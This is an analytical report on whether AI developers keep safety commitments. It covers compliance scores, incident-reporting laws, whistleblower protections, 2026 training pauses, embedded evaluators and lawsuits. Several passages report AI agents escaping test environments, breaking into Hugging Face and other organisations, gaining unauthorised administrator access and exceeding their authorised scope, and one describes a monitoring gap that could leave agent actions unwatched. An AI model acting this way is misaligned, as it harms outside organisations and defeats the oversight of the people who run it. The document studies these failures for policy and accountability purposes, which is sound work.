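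The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 criteria, or 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues think the early signers' ordinary business practices probably fitted the commitments better. If so, much of the difference isn't evidence that signing changed anyone's conduct.

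A low score also doesn't prove that a company broke its word, since a company that protects its models perfectly but publishes nothing about it gets zero. This probably affects the scores for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because explaining defences in detail may help a thief. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting them. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, but only the lower figure fits the scores they describe. Three companies met two of the three criteria and two others can have met at most one each, which makes at most eight points out of a possible 48.

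The scoring can also be too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of them had no products that generate either. The results are better evidence of how little outsiders can verify than of how many companies cheated.

The promises companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 are closer to a norm against reckless deployment. Sixteen companies made them initially and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If they could not bring a risk below its threshold, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They also promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they would do all this,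 before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) describes the framework as the way for companies to show that they had kept these promises.

When the deadline came, The Midas Project (2025) found that most of the original 16 signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. Meta had published its framework shortly before the deadline. xAI had only a draft at the time and published the final version in August 2025, so it was late but did not refuse, and bad publicity may have sped it up. By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. In July 2026, nearly a year and a half after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported that Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai still had not published one.

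Publishing a framework is the easiest of the Seoul promises to check, but it does not show that a company will hold back a dangerous model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an unrealistic standard does not fully explain the low scores.

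These scores measure what a company promises, regardless of whether it keeps the promise. They matter for detection because an observer can't catch a company breaking a promise that is too vague to test. Under most of the frameworks, the company "may consider" major steps such as a pause, or will take them "as appropriate". A developer that briefly considers a pause and then continues has complied with that wording. All 12 companies also scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate.

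A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), FLI's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Outsiders can detect such changes by comparing versions of a framework, but they can't as easily tell whether the company learned something that justified the change. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often gave no clear reason.

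FLI's index is the latest broad assessment of the industry. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI fell from a C+ and xAI from a D in the previous edition, which Cumming (2025) announced in December in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*.

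The index measures more than whether companies keep their promises, and FLI is not a neutral judge. One indicator is whether a company's staff and leaders have endorsed FLI's own superintelligence statement. The panel includes Stuart Russell, who signed that statement, and David Krueger, who initiated the extinction statement of 2023. Somebody who thinks those statements exaggerate the danger could reasonably discount the grades. The facts FLI collected, such as which companies have published a framework, are more reliable because anybody can check them.

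### Who must report an incident, and how quickly

Some governments now require AI companies to report incidents. California's SB 53 was already in force during the incidents of 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq. In the European Union, a non-binding code of practice sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act's rules on the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the code, xAI has signed its safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. The table shows the Future of Life Institute's summary of the reporting deadlines.

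| Rules | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | The state | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it | The relevant authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |

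If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell an authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. *SB 53* also lets members of the public report incidents in California, so a company that finds an intruder in its network could tell the state without waiting for the developer whose model caused the intrusion.

The deadlines are short, but they start only when a developer discovers the incident or, for New York's 72 hours, when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. New York's second trigger partly deals with companies that delay their conclusions. Under either rule, though, a company with poor monitoring may discover an incident months later and still report on time.

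The definition of an incident is an even bigger gap. Both state laws cover what they call critical safety incidents, of which there are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

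The California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If a model broke into another company's computers and caused $10 million in damage but hurt nobody, its developer would have to report this only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way described. Several of the 2026 break-ins may therefore have fallen outside the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI has since asked the state to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for behaviour that could breach a third party's security. This would also help developers discover incidents, which they must do before they can report them.

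The public may learn little even when a company reports on time. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, along with the confidential summaries of internal deployment risks that large developers must submit. The state may share incident reports with legislators, the governor, federal officials and other agencies, but it must first weigh trade secrets and security, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The Office of Emergency Services will issue anonymised yearly summaries, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

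This secrecy is useful because a detailed report could teach criminals how to repeat an attack, and companies may report more candidly in private. But it also limits how well the reports can support a norm. If California learns that a developer had a serious incident and publishes only a brief mention without naming it, other developers can't tell which rival to blame and customers can't avoid that company, though the state could still impose a legal penalty.

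In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) nevertheless found that 70% to 91% of surveyed experts, depending on the risk, agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would effectively reduce it. For whistleblower protections, the range was 66% to 75%. The ratings assumed that the law would require these measures, companies would carry them out well and competent regulators would oversee them, so they reflect what experts think such rules could achieve, not how well current rules work.

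### What protects an insider who speaks up

When only staff can see a violation, reporting depends on whether they feel safe enough to speak. This became a public issue in June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI had been in dispute with departing staff over contracts that barred them from criticising the company and put their shares at risk if they did. The signers asked companies to stop using such agreements to block criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, which suggests that they did not feel safe speaking openly.

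SB 53 grants part of what they asked for. It bars a company from retaliating against a covered employee who tells the authorities that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on their response. Illinois's SB 315 contains matching provisions, according to FLI. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act.

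Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who discovers that a test was skipped may not qualify. The article also criticizes the law for providing no compensatory or punitive damages, so an employee who wins in court may still end up worse off.

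LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the law doesn't protect outside evaluators, whether they report a danger or help a government investigation. This gap matters more since September, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Those evaluators may be the first outsiders to see a risky internal deployment, but their protection will depend on their contracts.

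Company policies fill some of the gaps. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy, while Google and Meta described theirs to FLI in a survey. FLI scored the policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 features. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and the other five companies each averaged 1 or less. FLI gave zero wherever it found no information, so the low scores partly reflect secrecy. No company got any points for checking whether people who reported something suffered retaliation over the following year.

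A good policy also doesn't guarantee that people who speak out will be treated well. Meta obtained an arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Her dispute isn't about AI safety, but an AI researcher at Meta could easily conclude from it that criticizing the company is risky.

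The best evidence on whether staff feel safe speaking up would be an anonymous survey. FLI considers it good practice for a company to run one and for at least 70% of staff to agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. No frontier developer appears to have published such a result, and no independent survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked a representative sample of AI company employees this question. Without that data, outsiders can only guess from individual cases, which leave out people who stay silent.

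### How likely it is that somebody speaks up

People often assume that a large company can't keep a secret because too many employees know it. Probability supports this up to a point. Suppose that *n* insiders know about a violation and that each has an independent probability *p* of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one report is

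1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each insider independently has a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one reports it is about 10% with ten insiders and about 63% with 100. A violation that 100 people know about would therefore come out more often than not, even though each of them is almost certain to stay silent.

This argument is weak where it assumes independence, because employees of one company have a lot in common. If management fires one critic, everyone else becomes more afraid at the same time. The same secrecy agreement may bind the whole staff. If the whole team thinks that the model is safe and the skipped test was a formality, none of them sees anything to report, however brave they are. A team that hires people who share its outlook can have this problem without anyone intending to hide anything.

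Suppose that in 80% of cases, fear, contracts or a shared belief silences every insider, and that in the other 20%, each insider has a 5% chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 1%.

| Insiders who know | Chance of a report if they decide independently | Chance if the same cause can silence them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 20% |

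In the last column, adding people soon stops helping because the chance cannot exceed 20% while the common cause remains. The true chance could be even lower if each person assumes somebody else will speak up. A company can also reduce the number of insiders by giving fewer people access to the model.

The chance of detection affects whether publicity can work at all. In the earlier example of two competing companies, a company gained 1 by deploying alone and lost 3 if it was caught. The expected penalty exceeds the gain only when the chance of detection is above one third. If violations can be detected only through insiders, and each insider independently has a 1% chance of reporting one, reaching that level takes 41 insiders. At a detection chance of 63%, a company would hold back if it thought its rival was at least 53% likely to do the same. At 20%, it would deploy even if it was certain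 that its rival would hold back.

A few outsiders with access can help as much as many employees, because they have a different employer and may have different beliefs about the danger. If three independent evaluators each have a 30% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one reports it is about 66%, slightly higher than for 100 independent employees with a 1% chance each. But the evaluators have to be independent in practice. FLI notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay their outside testers, and a tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to soften criticism.

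### How the 2026 incidents came to light

The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how detection works in practice. Engadget reports that an OpenAI model escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of three organisations. Another incident involved a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. Google also had an incident in May. The disclosure lag is the time between an incident and when the authorities or the public learn of it.

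| Incident | Date in 2026 | Who discovered or disclosed it | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Anthropic, on 30 July | About 13 to 17 weeks for the earliest, if it happened in April |
| Google | May | Unclear | Unclear |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Unclear; the government learned of it on 10 September | 84 days |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, on 16 July | 3 days after the attack ended |

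The Hugging Face attack came to light fastest, and the victim disclosed it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face went public, that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. A victim has a strong reason to look for an intruder and doesn't need the developer's permission to talk about it, but can usually report only that somebody broke in. The public had to wait for OpenAI to disclose that AI agents were probably responsible and that the agents were its own.

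Anthropic's breaches took much longer to become public than the three days in Hugging Face's case. The Anadolu Agency reported that they happened during badly configured tests dating back to April, and that Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July. A disclosure lag includes both the time a company takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to disclose it, so a company with a long lag may still deserve credit if it found the breach by searching its old records.

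The same uncertainty applies to the 84 days before the government heard about the Medicare portal. If the developer noticed the problem in June, it kept quiet for most of the summer. If it noticed in September, it reported promptly but had failed to monitor its own system for weeks. Either would be a serious failure, but only the first would be deliberate concealment. Outsiders could tell which had happened if developers were required to publish both the date of an incident and the date they discovered it.

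Companies also disclose incidents that nobody outside the company seems to have noticed. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* describes one such disclosure. Voluntary disclosure is valuable, and a norm that punished it harshly would soon end it. But companies choose which incidents to disclose, so the number disclosed is a poor guide to how many occurred. A developer that monitors its systems better and reports more openly will even appear to have a worse record.

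It also matters whether an incident was an accident or a knowing violation, in which somebody decided to go ahead without a precaution they knew the risk required. In an accident, nobody at the company intended the harm or knew a precaution had failed. The break-ins of 2026 look mostly like accidents, because the companies had meant to keep the models inside test environments. An accident can still be reckless if staff knew the isolation was weak and ran the test anyway. If a company discovers an accident and deliberately misses a legal deadline to report it, the accident becomes a knowing violation.

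The break-ins came to light partly because they affected other organisations, which could find traces in their own systems. A developer that knowingly skips a test before using a model internally may hurt nobody at first, and the only evidence is in its own records. So the 2026 incidents show that outsiders can learn about accidents within days or months, but they provide very little evidence of how often companies knowingly take risks with models that only their staff can see.

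## How developers, governments and customers have responded to violations

If a norm against reckless deployment already binds AI developers, they should hold back risky systems even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, and those that don't should face consequences. There are a few signs of both, nearly all from the second half of 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

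### From the pause letter to a dropped pledge

The labs kept training after the pause letter of March 2023. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and in July Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI. OpenAI may have done roughly what the letter asked for a while, since Altman said in April that it was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. But he also criticised the letter and gave no sign that OpenAI had changed its plans because of it, so the delay seems to have been the company's normal schedule.

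Anthropic made a more demanding promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which matches precautions to a model's capabilities. It promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on risk reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", which lists aims for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026), a post on a personal blog, points out that the aims are public goals and not commitments, so Anthropic can miss one without breaking its word.

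According to the blog gu-log, Anthropic did not want to follow rules that no other company followed. OpenAI and Google had published similar frameworks, but neither had promised to stop training, and the US government had pushed for less regulation. The blog's claim that no other company made such a promise is slightly overstated, given the Seoul commitments of 2024, but most of the frameworks that followed were too vague for anyone to tell when those commitments applied.

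Anthropic behaved as Bicchieri's theory predicts for someone who follows a rule only if others do. It stopped complying when it no longer expected others to comply, though it still said the danger was serious. A company that only wanted to race would have given the same reason, so the episode doesn't show how much the pledge had restrained Anthropic.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI was the first to slow down after the attack on Hugging Face. On 7 August it announced that it would delay its next model, Astra, whose hacking skills might reach the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*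 (2026), published eleven days later, gave the attack and the early evidence about Astra as the reasons for a wider pause. Anthropic disclosed its own pauses at the end of the month, and Nolan (2026) called it the second of the leading labs to do so.

| Public since | Company | What it held back | Reason it gave | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Development and release of Astra | Possible "critical" cyber capability | Limited release from 3 September |
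| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra | After two weeks; the largest planned run restarted on 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Some higher-risk training, and outside cyber tests | Time to add monitoring and strengthen isolation | Training paused for several weeks; no end date given for the outside tests |
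| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet | After 11 days, on 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI dropped the planned October release |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. The last row comes from a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed.

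OpenAI also limited what customers could do with Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the critical level, meaning it could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers got access to the full capabilities.

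The companies gave something up by taking these steps, but the training pauses were short and partial. OpenAI kept doing smaller-scale training during its August pause, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Its September pause lasted 11 days, about 6% of the six months that the 2023 letter asked for. Most of the pauses also came after something had gone wrong. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

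### Why the companies held back

A norm could explain this restraint, but so could each company's own safety policy, fear of the law, or ordinary commercial interest.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explains the Astra delay well. It required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards, and OpenAI compared its response to the steps it took in June 2025, when its models approached the framework's "high" level for biology. Altman wrote that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). He was citing a commitment that OpenAI made itself and can change on its own. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was already redrafting the framework.

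Something other than a written duty to pause probably persuaded Anthropic to stop some training for several weeks. The company had dropped its pause pledge in February, and in mid-August it said that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

Commercial interest alone could explain the developers' responses. A developer whose agents escape may lose its own secrets, and California alleges that some of OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Anthropic said it wanted time for real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes (isolated test environments), according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A company that cared only about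 its property and its customers might have wanted the same. A developer can also restrict a model's hacking skills and still earn some income from them, since OpenAI now offers a separate cyber model to selected customers. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain this way, because the company gave up sales of a nearly finished product, though another break-in might have cost it more.

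Legal exposure is hard to rule out as a cause of the August pauses because it began so early. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began investigating the industry during the summer. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) adds that state attorneys general had already secured safety commitments from OpenAI when it restructured, on decisions such as how to test an unreleased model and when to resume training. California opened its formal investigation only in September, too late to have caused the pauses, but any competent lawyer would have recommended caution by August.

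The companies' stated reasons for the pauses were mostly about their own models and security. If a norm had caused the pauses, the companies would likely have mentioned what other developers were doing or expected of them. Anthropic did call for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", but a company asks for such a mechanism when it thinks the existing expectations are too weak.

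Anthropic took some precautions before telling the public about them. Gizmodo reports that it began moving employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy work in early April, nearly four months before it disclosed any break-in. It also disclosed its training pauses only afterwards or while they were under way. A company that wanted only public credit would have announced the pauses sooner. This is evidence for a private motive, such as real concern about safety or fear of losing valuable secrets, and against peer pressure, since rivals can't approve of a pause they don't know about.

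OpenAI was more open about starting its September pause than about ending it. The public knew of the pause by 25 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October but that OpenAI announced this only on 23 October. During those 22 days, a rival that held back because it believed OpenAI was still paused would have been wrong. If restraint in the industry depends on mutual trust, companies would need to announce promptly both when they pause and when they resume.

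OpenAI had a reasonable case for resuming training. It had blocked internet access from its training environments, set teams of AI agents to break out of them, and fixed the flaws the agents found. In a statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said the agents had found no easy route to the internet that also hid their activity from its monitors. But nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed all the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risk, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, and they said they had not verified this.

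Internal records would be the best way to tell the explanations apart. Minutes or messages from August could show whether executives mentioned their rivals, their lawyers, their customers or the text of their own policy. A costly pause by a developer that had suffered no incident, faced no investigation and expected no publicity would also be strong evidence of a motive other than self-protection. The FTC has demanded internal documents from both companies and California has requested some from OpenAI, so some of this evidence may eventually become public.

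### The promise to let evaluators in

On 12 September, Amodei promised embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. Altman matched the promise the same day, which is the clearest case of one company responding to another. Musk, Hassabis and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also posted in support of the idea. This looks like the start of a norm, because the leaders could see one another commit and any who stayed silent would have stood out.

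Within a week, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had said what they thought the promise should mean. Their open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), calls on companies to use several evaluators with different expertise. Under its conditions, evaluators would control what they publish, disclose the terms of their access, have no other significant business with the company, and receive no payment that depends on their findings. A company's conduct is easier to check against these conditions than against most expert statements on AI.

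Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, with which it has run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That choice failed one of the letter's conditions. Anthropic also pays for the work, which the letter permits if the fee doesn't depend on the result. In October the company came closer to keeping its promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit, had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. In early November METR published a report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of new models. The report worried people in the field and prompted calls for new regulation, so Anthropic's openness has produced at least some unflattering results.

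OpenAI took until 16 November to sign agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how AI models behave. Altman had promised access like an employee's. The agreements give much less:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
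- METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and its monitoring. OpenAI concedes that the first of these assessments is narrower than METR had proposed.
- Transluce has six weeks to review the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. She said employees often point out what an investigator has missed. Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI decides much of what the evaluators may see and, in many cases, whom they may interview. Mother Jones' publisher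 has sued OpenAI, but critics who have not sued make the same complaint.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen them. The terms also include real protections, since OpenAI can't remove a finding from Apollo's reports merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the partners credible and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, given that Apollo Research had argued only seven weeks earlier, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), that meaningful testing requires the same access an employee has.

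OpenAI's critics treated the shortfall as a broken promise, as one would expect if a normative expectation existed. Their disapproval hasn't yet secured better terms. It may also have become harder for OpenAI's staff to help evaluators. In October the company fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Such fear could silence many potential informants, whatever the real reason for the dismissals.

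### What the incidents have cost

Governments have imposed more pressure than punishment so far.

| Who acted | Action in 2026 | Position at the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, each over 50 pages long | Collecting documents; plans to question executives |
| US Senate | Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September | An inquiry, with no power to fine |
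| Australian parliament | A hearing | Publicity, with no penalty attached |
| California | Investigation in September, lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November | No court has tested the allegations |

CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirms the subpoenas. In September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that end in real hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

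The most serious threat is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading consumers about how safely it tests its models. He wants a court to order safer testing and make the company pay for its violations. His office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times and has answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's response that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major lab has found. Bonta said in September that he was examining Anthropic too.

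The accusation of misleading consumers would give public promises some legal force. If OpenAI told people that it tested models under strict controls but didn't, the state can seek a penalty without proving what a careful developer should do. But a company can protect itself by promising less or by replacing commitments with goals.

How much OpenAI might pay depends heavily on how a court counts violations. California's law on unfair competition allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each one. If each of the 80 incidents counted once, the maximum would be $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If the court counted each misled customer and there were a million, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. The state also has a financial reason to avoid harming the industry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California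 companies attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta's decision to sue anyway makes the threat of further action more believable.

Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, but over claims that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. Those cases could be expensive for OpenAI without deterring a risky internal deployment.

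Employees have put pressure on developers by leaving. Amodei published his September essay after researchers had left Anthropic and warned publicly about existential danger, CNBC reports. One of them, Jacob Coxon, left before his equity vested, according to NDTV. A resignation that costs someone money is more convincing than signing a statement, and the order of events is consistent with a developer listening to engineers it might lose. But Amodei had warned about these dangers for years, so the departures may have affected the essay's timing more than its content.

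OpenAI's reported revenue rose, which suggests that customers did not leave in large numbers in protest. None of the revenue figures available is audited, and most come from unnamed sources. The Business Times put OpenAI's annualised revenue above $40 billion in mid-August, and Axios put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion at the end of September. Such figures usually multiply a recent month by 12, and the two reports may not have counted the same things, so the true growth could be much smaller than the 75% they imply. Anthropic's reported rate of more than $65 billion can't show how customers reacted, because it dates from the end of July, when the company had only just disclosed its first break-ins.

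Investors don't seem to have been put off either. Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was seeking to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. Sales and valuations might have risen faster without the break-ins, but this evidence gives chief executives little reason to fear that customers or investors will punish another.

### From a voluntary accord to binding rules

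The White House accord of 29 September could help turn a loose expectation into a rule. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all signed the same text, so each knows what the others have promised. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Anthropic and OpenAI cite it when explaining their evaluator programmes, which is some evidence that it affects what they do.

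A shared text can also lower the standard, because a developer that has promised more elsewhere has an obvious reason to cite the easier commitment. As Mowshowitz points out, OpenAI presented its agreements in November as support for its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September. The accord calls for independent assessment, and four limited assessments plausibly satisfy that, but they don't provide the employee-like access Altman had promised.

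State laws have the advantage that developers can't withdraw from them, but California's SB 53 limits civil penalties to $1 million per violation. OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes, even at the lower revenue figure of $40 billion a year. The reporting duties may affect behaviour more than the fines, because a report can lead to a lawsuit, an investigation or bad publicity. Members of Congress are discussing a stronger rule that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits.

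Outsiders can check whether a company that signed the accord has appointed an external auditor, but they need to see the contract to know how much the auditor may examine.

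## Whether the statements reach people who disagree

Expert statements that convince only people who were already worried put little extra pressure on developers. To persuade someone who disagrees, a statement has to reach them, and they have to believe that the signers are informed and sincere. Even then, they may not change their mind. A voter may never have heard of a letter, while an executive at a rival company may know it well but consider it marketing.

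### How many people have heard of them

Apparently no pollster has asked the public whether they know of any of the five main statements. The closest figure comes from the Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Straits Times, where 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Amodei had published his essay days earlier, so many of them were probably thinking of him and the other chief executives, and may not have known that any employees had signed a letter. People also tend to claim to know a story once a pollster has described it to them.

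The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 people in June and July 2026 and found that nearly 8 in 10 had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. The remaining fifth or so have probably not heard of experts' letters about it.

In April 2023, 69% of the 20,810 American adults polled by YouGov (2023) supported the six-month pause. But YouGov told them in the question that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. The result therefore shows what people think of the request once they know about it, but not how many already knew.

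*From Catastrophic to Concrete* found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Many people read a headline without searching for more, so the statements may have reached a large audience that never searched for these terms. The data also end before the statements and incidents of 2026.

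### Why members of the public disagree

The most detailed evidence on people who reject a statement is from 2023. Rethink Priorities had found that 26% of Americans disagreed with the extinction statement. It then asked a new sample, and 31.2% disagreed. The researchers asked these people why and sorted their answers by theme. Some gave more than one reason. The last column shows how common each reason was in the whole sample, which is the share of those who disagreed who gave it, multiplied by 31.2%.

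| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | Share of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | 7% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | 7% |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% | 2% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 1% |

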